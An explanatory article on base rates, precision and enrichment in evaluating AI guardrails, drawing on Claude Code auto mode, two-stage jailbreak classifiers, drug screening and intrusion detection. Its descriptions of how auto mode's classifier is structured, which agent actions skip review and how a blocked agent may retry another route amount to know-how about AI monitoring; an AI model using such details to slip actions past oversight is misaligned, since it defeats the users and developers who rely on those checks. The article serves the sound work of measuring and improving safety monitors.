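# Base rates and enrichment in guardrail evaluation: how the share of unsafe cases changes when a filter selects what is reviewed

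## Guardrails, filters and the four counts behind every score

A guardrail is an automated check that allows, blocks or escalates an action or output of an AI system. Some guardrails read a chatbot's answers and stop those that would help someone make a weapon. Others check the commands that a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs on a user's machine) is about to run. To evaluate a guardrail, developers collect cases, establish which are unsafe, and count how often the guardrail's decision was right. The resulting scores depend not only on the guardrail but also on the base rate (the share of unsafe cases among all cases) and on any earlier filter that selected the cases. If the filter works at all, unsafe cases make up a larger share of what it selects than of the original traffic, and the enrichment factor measures how much larger.

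### Why guardrails come in stages

Careful checking takes time and money, and most of what an AI system does is harmless. Developers therefore often run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. The cheap check is an upstream filter, which determines the cases that the later stage, or a person, will review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detectors for Google's Gemini models, credits this arrangement to Viola and Jones, who predate language models. Their 2001 object detector used a layer that needed little computation to reject the vast majority of negative examples, and saved heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

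The first stage of a two-stage guardrail can use a low threshold for flagging, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second check. A false alarm then uses some extra computing, whereas if a flag meant a refusal, it would turn away a user with an innocent question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage guardrail against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets, and accepted that about 10% of ordinary traffic would also go on to the second stage. Their first-stage model needed roughly a third as much computing as the second. If the first stage uses one unit of computing per exchange, then a hundred exchanges use 100 units there and the ten escalated exchanges use about 30 more,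 so the first stage accounts for some 77% of the total. In the later version that Anthropic announced, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's own internal activations and so adds almost no computing.

An unsafe case that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the whole system can catch no more unsafe cases than its first stage does. This is the reason for tuning the first stage to flag too many cases rather than too few.

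The upstream filter can be a technical boundary rather than a classifier. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions at that boundary. According to OpenAI, Codex sends this reviewer the planned action and some recent context only when a request crosses the boundary. Scoring the reviewer on the cases it receives therefore tests it only on boundary-crossing requests.

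### A running case: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default mode, it asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without paying much attention. Auto mode hands most of those approvals to a classifier. Anthropic made it the default on several paid plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

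Most actions never reach the classifier because permission rules allow them first. A built-in allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads, text search and code navigation. Users can add their own rules, such as one that always permits a project's test command. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest user rules, such as those that allow any shell or Python command. Anthropic explains that these rules would otherwise let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier.

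File edits inside the project directory also go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control. The current documentation adds an exception for a list of paths that Anthropic protects. A write to one of these paths goes to the classifier even when an allow rule matches.

The classifier handles nearly everything else: shell commands, web fetches, external tools, file operations outside the project, and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take over part of a task). A few especially destructive deletions are handled separately. Anthropic calls the classifier "a second gate that runs after the permissions system".

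In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, this second gate has two stages. Stage 1 takes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, stage 2 takes the same input with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning before a verdict. Only stage 2 can block the action. Since the two prompts differ only at the end, stage 2 can reuse most of stage 1's computation. Anthropic says that any single-stage design faces a trade-off, because thorough reasoning reduces false alarms but takes more computation. The two-stage design therefore reserves that reasoning for the minority of actions that look suspicious.

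When stage 2 blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the human back in. The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default, and in many sessions the review now runs on Anthropic's servers. The error rates Anthropic published in March therefore apply to the earlier setup.

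In this system, "all cases" can mean at least three things: every tool call the agent makes, the calls that reach the classifier, or the calls that stage 1 flags. Each step filters out harmless calls, so the unsafe share is likely to differ among the three. The user's settings also affect which calls reach the classifier, so two installations of the same guardrail can have quite different caseloads. For example, Anthropic documents an option that suspends all the user's allow rules for shell commands and sends those commands to the classifier.

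### The four counts

Scoring any of these stages requires a verdict on each case that is independent of the guardrail. For auto mode, that verdict depends on what the user authorised. Force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a code repository, is acceptable if the user asked the agent to force-push that branch, but unsafe if the user asked it to "clean up the repo".

Suppose we have labels for 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and a filter flags 90 of the unsafe actions and 990 of the safe ones. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic and are not measurements of auto mode.

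| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Safe** | 990 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

"Positive" means the filter raised a flag, and "true" means the filter was right. So a false negative is an unsafe action the filter let pass, and a false positive is a safe action it flagged. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts and their totals.

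| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | unsafe cases ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall | flagged unsafe cases ÷ all unsafe cases | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False negative rate | unflagged unsafe cases ÷ all unsafe cases | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| False positive rate | flagged safe cases ÷ all safe cases | 990 ÷ 9,900 = 10% |
| Precision | flagged unsafe cases ÷ all flagged cases | 90 ÷ 1,080 = 8.3% |

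Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%, so a report needs to give only one of them. Precision and the false positive rate need not add up to 100%, but readers easily assume they do and take a false positive rate of 10% to mean that one flag in ten is wrong. In the example, the false positive rate is 10%, but 990 of the 1,080 flags are wrong, or about 92%. Both percentages are based on the same 990 false alarms, divided by all the safe actions for the false positive rate and by all the flags for the 92%.

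Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a poor measure of a filter when unsafe cases are rare. This filter gets 90 unsafe and 8,910 safe actions right, so its accuracy is 90%. A filter that flagged nothing would get all 9,900 safe actions right and score 99%.

### Reading across and reading down

In the table above, recall, the false negative rate and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row. Each row contains only unsafe cases or only safe ones, so the relative size of the two groups doesn't affect these rates. Precision is calculated from the "Flagged" column, which includes both groups, so it depends on how many of each there were to begin with.

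Precision changes with the share of unsafe actions, even when the filter stays the same. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are unsafe, the filter flags 900 of them and 900 of the 9,000 safe ones. Recall is still 90% and the false positive rate is still 10%, but precision rises from 8.3% to 50%. If only 10 of the 10,000 are unsafe, the filter flags 9 of them and 999 safe ones, and precision falls to 0.9%.

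The relation can be written out in full. The unsafe flagged cases, as a share of all cases, are the recall times the base rate. The safe flagged cases are the false positive rate times the remainder. Hence:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

For the original table this gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3% again. The base rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so precision measured on one population can't be applied to another without accounting for the base rate. Recall and the false positive rate carry over more easily, but only if the added unsafe actions are as easy to detect as the old ones and the safe actions are no more confusing than before, an assumption left unstated above.

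The direction of reading also determines how much labelling a measure requires. Reviewers can compute precision by labelling only the 1,080 flagged actions. To compute recall, they also need to count the unsafe actions that the filter missed, and those 10 are somewhere among the 8,920 unflagged actions.

### Which unit the table counts

The example counts actions, and every number in it would change if it counted sessions, prompts or whole exchanges between user and model instead. Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 200 sessions of 50 actions each, and count a session as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe action. The base rate per action is still 1%, but the share of unsafe sessions depends on how the 100 unsafe actions are distributed. It is 50% if each falls in a different session, about 40% if they are scattered at random, and 1% if they fill two sessions.

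Error rates also differ between actions and sessions. If a filter flags each safe action independently with 10% probability, more than 99% of entirely safe 50-action sessions would have at least one flag. Real flags tend to cluster, since a session full of deployment commands will have more flags than one spent renaming variables, so the true figure would be lower, though still far above 10%.

The counts also depend on what is defined as one "action". According to Anthropic, auto mode treats a chain of shell commands as one action, so a chain of five harmless commands and one dangerous one adds one unsafe case and no safe ones. Anthropic also says that in a setting called Code Mode, the classifier checks the agent's code once, before it runs, and does not check the tool calls inside it separately. A script with twenty tool calls is then one case when it could have been twenty. Cunningham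 and colleagues use a larger unit: their labels apply to an entire exchange, although their classifiers make predictions continuously while the answer is being generated.

The unit can change within a single publication. In its August announcement, Anthropic counts individual dangerous commands for an experiment with paid testers, but sessions containing a harmful action for real use. Each unit suits its purpose, but the two percentages have different denominators, so a base rate per command cannot be used in a precision formula based on sessions, or vice versa.

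## Why a filter raises the unsafe share, and how enrichment is computed

A flag is evidence about a case, and the precision formula from the previous section is Bayes' rule applied to that evidence. With p for the base rate, t for the recall and f for the false positive rate, it reads:

unsafe share after filtering = pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

The denominator is the share of all actions that the filter flags, which we can call s.

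Dividing both sides of the formula by p shows that the filter multiplies the unsafe share by t ÷ s. Because s is an average of t and f, weighted by p and 1 − p, it lies between them. If t is larger than f, s is smaller than t and the share rises. If t and f are equal, s equals both and the share stays at p. For example, a filter that flags a random tenth of all actions gives the reviewer fewer actions but leaves the unsafe share unchanged.

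If t is smaller than f, the unsafe share falls, and it is easy to build such a filter by accident. For example, a filter might flag commands with alarming words such as "kill" or "destroy". Programmers routinely use `kill` to stop processes, whereas an agent may need only a copy command to leak a password file. If this filter flags 10% of the 9,900 safe actions in the running example and 5% of the 100 unsafe ones, the reviewer receives 995 actions, of which 5 are unsafe. That share is 0.5%, half the base rate, so a random sample would be more useful to the reviewer.

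### The same step in odds

The odds that a case is unsafe are the number of unsafe cases against the number of safe ones. In the running example they start at 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. The filter keeps a fraction t of the first number and a fraction f of the second, so:

new odds = old odds × (t ÷ f)

The multiplier t ÷ f is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 90% ÷ 10% = 9, so the odds that an action is unsafe rise from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11. One unsafe action for every eleven safe ones is one in twelve, or 8.3%, the same share found earlier by counting.

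A flag from this filter multiplies the odds that an action is unsafe by nine, whatever the base rate, as long as t and f stay the same. The absence of a flag multiplies those odds by (1 − t) ÷ (1 − f), which here is one ninth.

### The cases that the filter lets go

Among the 8,920 actions that the filter did not flag, 10 are unsafe, or 0.11%. The two shares are tied together, because every unsafe action is on one side of the split or the other. Weighted by the size of each side, they must average to the base rate:

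(10.8% × 8.33%) + (89.2% × 0.11%) = 0.9% + 0.1% = 1%

The filter sorts actions into flagged and unflagged groups without changing the total number of unsafe actions, which stays at 100. If the unsafe share rises in one group, it must therefore fall in the other. It rises by more than seven percentage points in the small flagged group and falls by less than one in the large unflagged group. A team that finds that one in twelve reviewed actions is unsafe has learned nothing alarming about the agent as a whole, because its overall unsafe rate is still one in a hundred.

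Though small, the 0.11% represents a tenth of all the unsafe actions. At the same rates, an agent fleet that takes a million actions a day would get about 1,000 unsafe ones past the filter.

### The enrichment factor

The enrichment factor is the unsafe share of the flagged subset divided by the base rate. For the running example it is 8.33% ÷ 1%, or 8.3. The derivation above has already supplied a second formula for the same number:

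enrichment factor = precision ÷ base rate = recall ÷ share flagged

The filter sends 10.8% of the actions to review, and these include 90% of the unsafe ones, so the enrichment is again 90 ÷ 10.8 = 8.3. The first calculation requires the base rate and labels for the flagged cases. The second requires the recall and the share flagged, but the share flagged can be counted without labels.

The enrichment factor of 8.3 is close to the likelihood ratio of 9 but not equal to it. Both have recall on top. The likelihood ratio divides it by the share of safe actions flagged (10%), and the enrichment factor by the share of all actions flagged (10.8%), which includes the unsafe ones. Writing L for the likelihood ratio, we can turn one into the other:

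enrichment factor = L ÷ [1 + p(L − 1)]

As p approaches zero, the denominator approaches 1 and the enrichment factor approaches L. The gap between the enrichment factor and L widens as p increases. The table shows the same filter, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, applied to four populations.

| Base rate | Share flagged | Precision | Enrichment factor | 1 ÷ share flagged | 1 ÷ base rate |
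|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.9% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 8.3 | 9.3 | 100 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Precision and enrichment move in opposite directions down the table, even though the filter is the same in every row. On a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe, the filter looks precise but barely raises the unsafe share. On traffic where one case in a thousand is unsafe, it raises that share almost ninefold, but more than 99% of the cases it flags are safe.

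### Two ceilings

The last two columns of the table are upper limits on the factor. The factor equals both precision ÷ p and recall ÷ s, and neither precision nor recall can exceed 100%, so the factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ p or 1 ÷ s. The lower limit applies, which is 1 ÷ s when the filter flags more cases than there are unsafe ones, and 1 ÷ p when it flags fewer.

First-stage filters in guardrails usually flag far more cases than are unsafe, because developers would rather flag harmless cases than miss unsafe ones. Their enrichment depends heavily on how much they flag. The first stage that Cunningham and colleagues describe sends about 10% of ordinary traffic on to the next stage. If nearly all traffic is harmless, that first stage can enrich at most about tenfold, however good its classifier is.

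Comparing a factor with its ceilings also gives the filter's recall (the factor multiplied by s) and precision (the factor multiplied by p). The running filter's factor of 8.33 is 90% of the 9.26 that its flag rate allows, so its recall is 90%. It is 8.3% of the 100 that the base rate would allow, so its precision is 8.3%.

### Two stages in a row

Suppose a second stage reviews the 1,080 flagged actions and flags 81 of the 90 unsafe ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Its recall on these actions is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, the same as the first stage's. It flags 180 actions in total, of which 81, or 45%, are unsafe.

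Measured against the set that entered it, the second stage has raised the unsafe share from 8.33% to 45%, a factor of 5.4. The first stage's factor was 8.33, and 8.33 × 5.4 = 45, the enrichment of the whole system over the original 1%. The factors multiply because the intermediate share cancels:

(share after stage 1 ÷ base rate) × (share after stage 2 ÷ share after stage 1) = share after stage 2 ÷ base rate

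This holds for any pair of stages, however much their mistakes overlap. But predicting the second factor from error rates measured on unfiltered cases requires that those rates stay the same after filtering.

The second stage has the same error rates as the first, but its enrichment factor is smaller because it starts from a set with a higher unsafe share. Each stage has a likelihood ratio of 9, so together they raise the odds that a case is unsafe from 1:99 to 81:99. Dividing the second stage's 45% by the original 1% gives a factor that wrongly includes the filter's enrichment as well as the reviewer's. Multiplying that factor by the first stage's 8.33 then gives 375, which is impossible because a 1% base rate caps the overall factor at 100.

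The third group is the 900 actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. Nine of them, or 1%, are unsafe. The flag multiplied their odds of being unsafe by nine and the clearance divided those odds by nine, so these actions are as risky as an average action before any filtering, and about nine times as risky as those the first stage never flagged. In a design like auto mode's, where only the second stage can block an action, both the cleared and the never-flagged actions run.

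### From drug screening and marketing

The enrichment factor is an established measure in drug discovery, where scoring candidates is also easier than checking them. A compound library can contain millions of molecules, and laboratory tests are slow. In virtual screening, a program first scores every molecule by how well it is likely to bind to a target protein, and chemists test only the highest-scoring molecules. The molecules that actually bind, called actives, correspond to unsafe actions, and the highest-scoring molecules correspond to the flagged subset. In *The power metric*, Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues (2017) say the enrichment factor is probably the most used metric in the field. They compute it from the same four counts as above.

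Statisticians and data miners call the enrichment factor lift. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, treat enrichment and lift as variants of one performance curve and mention marketing campaigns as another use. If a company mails the 10% of its customers that a model ranks highest, and they include 30% of the eventual buyers, the lift is 3. Their curve plots recall against the fraction tested, so the enrichment factor at any point is recall divided by that fraction. Developers trace the same curve for a guardrail when they lower its flagging threshold.

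Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, showed that the enrichment factor does not depend on how well a method ranks cases on either side of the cutoff. An active compound at the top of the list counts the same as one just above the cutoff. This matters if reviewers work down a queue and run out of time, but not if they review every flagged case.

A large enrichment factor also doesn't guarantee a good guardrail. Lopes and colleagues compare two methods on 10,000 compounds, 1% of which are active. The first has 90% recall and a 40% false positive rate, and the second has 51% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a difference of 50 points in both cases. The first selects 4,050 compounds, including 90 actives, for an enrichment of 2.2 (the paper misprints the share of actives as 5.7%). The second selects 150, including 51 actives, for an enrichment of 34. A chemist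 who needs a few good leads will prefer the second method, but as the first stage of a guardrail it would let 49 of every 100 unsafe actions through without review.

### The ceiling problem

Drug researchers have argued for years about the ceilings, because a benchmark's makers set the highest possible score when they choose how many inactive compounds to include. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, gives the limit as the smaller of 1 ÷ (fraction selected) and 1 + R, where R is the ratio of inactives to actives. The second term equals 1 ÷ p. With ten actives and 90 inactives, a perfect method that selects the top 10% scores 10. With ten actives and 40 inactives, the top 10% has room for only five compounds, so the same method scores 5. Nicholls adds that the limit starts to compress scores before a method reaches it.

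Lopes and colleagues simulated how enrichment falls as actives become more common. They generated ranked lists of 5,000 compounds at a fixed model quality, selected the top 1%, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Average enrichment was 17.2 with 1% actives in the list, 13.9 with 5%, and 5.0 with 20%, the maximum possible at that base rate. Meanwhile, the precision of the selection rose from 17% to 100%. The standard deviation of enrichment at 20% was zero only because every run reached the maximum, where a good model and an excellent one would get the same score.

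Nicholls objects that a metric should describe the method, not the mix of cases in the test set. He prefers ROC enrichment, which is the fraction of actives found divided by the fraction of inactives found, at a given fraction of inactives. This is the same as the likelihood ratio. It is undefined when the selection contains no inactives, because the false positive rate is then zero, as happened in the 20% simulation. Lopes and colleagues instead propose t ÷ (t + f), which stays between 0 and 1. For the filter in the running example it is 0.9, the precision the filter would have if half of all cases were unsafe.

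De Winter and Lopes (2018) point out in *Reply to the comment made by Šicho, Vorśilák and Svozil* that all these measures are recall divided by the share selected, the false positive rate, or the sum of the two error-curve coordinates, t and f. Anyone with the full counts can convert one measure into another. The dispute is about which measure can safely be reported alone, and an enrichment factor can't safely be reported without its base rate.

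One fix is to divide the enrichment factor by its maximum possible value. *ES-Screen*, a paper on a drug-screening method, mainly reports this relative enrichment because the plain factor depends on the number of actives. Relative enrichment is the number of actives found divided by the smaller of the number selected and the number of actives in the set, so it equals the larger of precision and recall. For the filter in the running example, it equals the recall, 90%. Another fix is to publish the maximum beside the score. *DOCKSTRING* (2021) does this for a benchmark that ranks about a billion purchasable compounds, where the maximum enrichment is 1,000.

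Fixed verbal grades make the problem worse. *Prodrug-ML*, a paper on predicting which molecules make suitable prodrugs, grades an enrichment factor below 2 as "minimal", 5 to 20 as "significant" and 40 or more as "extremely high". On that scale, the running filter's enrichment is "significant" at a base rate of 1% and "minimal" at 50%. Even a flawless filter would only just reach "moderate" at a 50% base rate.

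The ceiling on enrichment does the most harm when the real task has a far lower base rate than the benchmark. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, estimate that virtual screening needs an enrichment of around 1,000 to compete with testing compounds at random on an industrial scale. The widely used DUD-E benchmark has on average 61 decoys (presumed inactives) per active, which caps enrichment at about 62, so it cannot be used to show that a method reaches 1,000.

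Their solution is the second formula above, which divides recall on a set of known actives by the share flagged in a separate set of random compounds. The result doesn't depend on the proportion of actives in the benchmark, and its only ceiling is 1 ÷ (share selected). When they re-analysed existing DUD-E results, the two methods nearly agreed at a selection of 1%, with one model's median enrichment at 21 by the old method and 23 by the new. At a selection of 0.1%, the old method gave 42 and the new one gave 77, which is above the average cap.

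The method is attractive for guardrails because the random compounds need no labels. A developer could run a filter over a collection of known unsafe actions to get recall, and over unlabelled traffic to get the share flagged. The accuracy of the resulting enrichment estimate depends on how closely the collected unsafe actions match those in the traffic. Brocidiacono and colleagues similarly require the random compounds to come from the same chemical space as the actives.

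### Factors computed from few unsafe cases

An enrichment factor computed from thousands of cases can still be a rough estimate if few of them are unsafe, because its uncertainty depends mostly on the number of unsafe cases. If the first row of the table describes a test set of 10,000 actions, 10 of them unsafe, and the filter flags 9 of those 10, the factor is 8.9. If the filter had flagged only 8, the factor would have been 7.9.

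For a recall of 9 out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice that behaves well with small counts, runs from 60% to 98%. If we treat the share flagged as exact, the factor could be from 5.9 to 9.7. With 90 out of 100, as in the original example, the interval is 83% to 94% for recall and 7.6 to 8.7 for the factor. Adding 10,000 safe actions to the smaller test set would barely narrow its interval, since the simple formula that Ash and Hughes-Oliver give for the variance of recall divides by the number of actives, not the size of the library.

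They also warn that this simple formula is not quite right when the cutoff is "the top 1% of this list", because the threshold then depends on the list itself. A guardrail with a threshold fixed in advance avoids this problem. But guardrail comparisons are subject to their second warning, that two methods tested on the same cases tend to succeed and fail together, so treating their scores as independent can miss a real difference between them.

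The base rate adds more uncertainty to the enrichment factor when it is estimated from a separate, small sample. Nicholls gives the rule of thumb that, for rare events, the 95% range of a count is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root, whatever the sample size. Suppose reviewers label all 1,080 flagged actions and find a precision of 8.3%, but estimate the base rate from 1,000 random actions, 10 of them unsafe. The range for that count is 10 plus or minus about 6.3, which puts the base rate between 0.37% and 1.63% and the enrichment factor between 5.1 and 22.6.

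The upper end of that range is impossible. The filter flags 10.8% of all actions, so its enrichment factor cannot exceed 9.3. A base rate of 0.37% would also mean that only 37 of the 10,000 actions were unsafe, but reviewers have already found 90. Checking an estimate against the ceilings catches such contradictions without more labelling.

The range is also lopsided, because underestimating the base rate by a given amount raises the factor by 14, while overestimating it by the same amount lowers the factor by only 3. Errors in the denominator therefore tend to inflate the average estimate. Brocidiacono and colleagues note that both their formula and the traditional one are biased, as simple ratios of estimates generally are, and leave an unbiased version to future work. In the meantime, they recommend paying close attention to the confidence intervals, especially the lower bound. In their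 own results, for example, the docking program Vina reached a maximum enrichment of 50 on one protein, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 100.

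## The case for reporting precision among the cases that reach review

In the running example, a reviewer who works through the 1,080 flagged actions finds that one in twelve is unsafe. The reviewer never sees the 8,920 actions that the filter let through, and gains little from a false positive rate calculated over all 9,900 safe actions. Precision, the share of flagged actions that are unsafe, is the figure that matters to the reviewer.

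Precision also makes it easy to estimate reviewers' workload. Dividing 1 by precision gives the average number of flags a reviewer must read for each unsafe case found, which is 12 at a precision of 8.3% and 2 at 50%. In a fleet that takes a million actions a day, the same filter would raise 108,000 flags, 9,000 of them on unsafe actions. At a minute per flag, reading them all would take 1,800 hours, or 225 eight-hour shifts, every day, which few readers would guess from a false positive rate of 10%.

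A team that measures precision on its own live queue, rather than on a benchmark, doesn't have to guess the base rate, because the cases in the queue already reflect the true rate.

### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

The best-known argument for this view comes from computer security. An intrusion detection system monitors a network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) asked how accurate such a system must be for its alarms to be worth investigating.

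He imagines a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day and has one or two attempted intrusions a day; his calculation uses two. He estimates from an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in logs that an average intrusion affects ten records, so twenty records in a million belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He groups the records into "events" of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

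Suppose the detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events. The officer gets two real alarms and about one false one a day, so about 66% of alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 0.7, the officer gets on average 1.4 real alarms for each false one, so about 58% are real. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision falls to about 2%. The table adds an intermediate row and the remaining combinations, calculated with the same formula.

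| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision, recall 1.0 | Precision, recall 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, perfect recall and an enrichment factor of about 980, the officer still has to open 51 alarms for each intrusion. Axelsson keeps these figures in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of August 2000, and concludes that developers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not against the number of false alarms that could possibly occur.

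At the lowest false positive rate in the table, there are only two or three alarms a day, and the officer could investigate every one. Axelsson still believes that a low share of real alarms would soon "teach" the officer to ignore all alarms. The phrase "safely ignore" in the 1999 text was changed to "(un)safely" in the journal version.

Axelsson offered this in 1999 as his own belief. The journal version adds some support from research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which he takes to suggest that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments in computer security and asked for some. He also cites a US Marine Corps manual from the 1940s that advises saboteurs to get past an alarm system during working hours, when the guards have grown used to false alarms.

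The base rate is an assumption. Axelsson says that real figures for attempted intrusions are hard to find, and both versions of his paper call his probabilities subjective. The results are sensitive to them. With one intrusion a day instead of two, still within his stated range, precision falls from 66% to 50%. If each intrusion touched a single record and the detector judged records one at a time, precision at the same false positive rate would be 17%. His broader conclusion depends less on the exact base rate, because it fails only if intrusions are common. He remarks that an installation where intrusions made up 30% of activity would have a serious problem anyway.

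The journal version also compares published detectors with Axelsson's requirement of 0.7 recall at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, which he converts to a precision between about 15% and 0.15%. These included every system he classed as an anomaly detector, meaning one that flags whatever is unusual for a user or machine. Three other systems came close to the requirement. One was the best performer in a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but recall in that test fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not increase correspondingly, and Axelsson suspects this was because the testers varied the attacks but left the harmless background traffic much the same.

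### Rare targets and human reviewers

Axelsson's officer stops looking at alarms. Experiments on visual search have found that even people who look at every case miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for tools in a simulated baggage search, with overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

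Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to observers ending their searches too early. After a long run of correct "nothing there" answers, observers spend less and less time on each display, until they stop in less time than it takes to find a tool.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these observers had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They ran a similar search with twenty young adults and got similar miss rates of 10%, 19% and 31% at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. But half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and once those corrections counted, their miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, the test could easily have missed a real effect, and 10% is still more than twice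 4%. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their answers. A reviewer of agent commands may not be able to correct a mistake, since an approved command can finish running before the reviewer notices it.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer there from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case was read by one of the practice's fourteen radiologists, who together missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the fifteen cancers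 that the practice had missed were found by all six.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory.

False positives moved the other way, from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference was not significant. At these rates, a positive reading multiplied the odds of cancer by nearly the same amount in the clinic (70% ÷ 20% = 3.5) and the laboratory (88% ÷ 27% = 3.3). A clear reading divided the odds by about 6 in the laboratory but only about 2.7 in the clinic, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic mainly made clear readings less informative.

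Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before answering "present", a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, for two reasons. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

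There are exceptions. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

The shift was also larger when observers learned after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because people searching for rare targets are usually told they were right to report nothing. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite shift when people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, people widen its definition. Judging whether a command exceeds what the user authorised is at least as much like sorting as like searching, and a reviewer who clears an unsafe action may never find out. Rarity could therefore make some command reviewers too lenient and others too strict. Most of the evidence so far is about pictures, though in one experiment 1,053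 testers approved or refused commands.

### What enrichment does for the reviewer

If rarity causes misses, a filter that raises the unsafe share may improve the reviewer's judgement as well as save time. We can use the luggage miss rates to estimate the gain, although nobody has shown that they apply to commands. A person who reads all 10,000 actions in the running example, where 1% are unsafe, would miss 30% of the 100 unsafe ones and catch 70. A person who reads only the 1,080 flagged actions, where 8.3% are unsafe, would miss roughly 16% of the 90 unsafe ones and catch about 76. The filter misses ten unsafe actions before review begins, but the reviewer still catches about six more while reading about a ninth as much. At these miss rates, the reviewer catches more with the filter than without it if the filter's recall is above about 83%.

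The same effect can make a reviewer look too good in testing. If the luggage rates apply, a reviewer would miss 7% of the unsafe cases in a test set where half the cases are unsafe. A developer who applied that figure to the real queue would expect the reviewer to catch 84 of the 90 unsafe actions, eight more than the reviewer would actually catch. The developer might also expect too many false alarms, because people are more willing to report a target when targets are common.

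Raising the overall unsafe share may not help reviewers catch a rare kind of unsafe action. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer whose queue is full of risky deletions could become good at judging deletions and still miss the one command that leaks a password.

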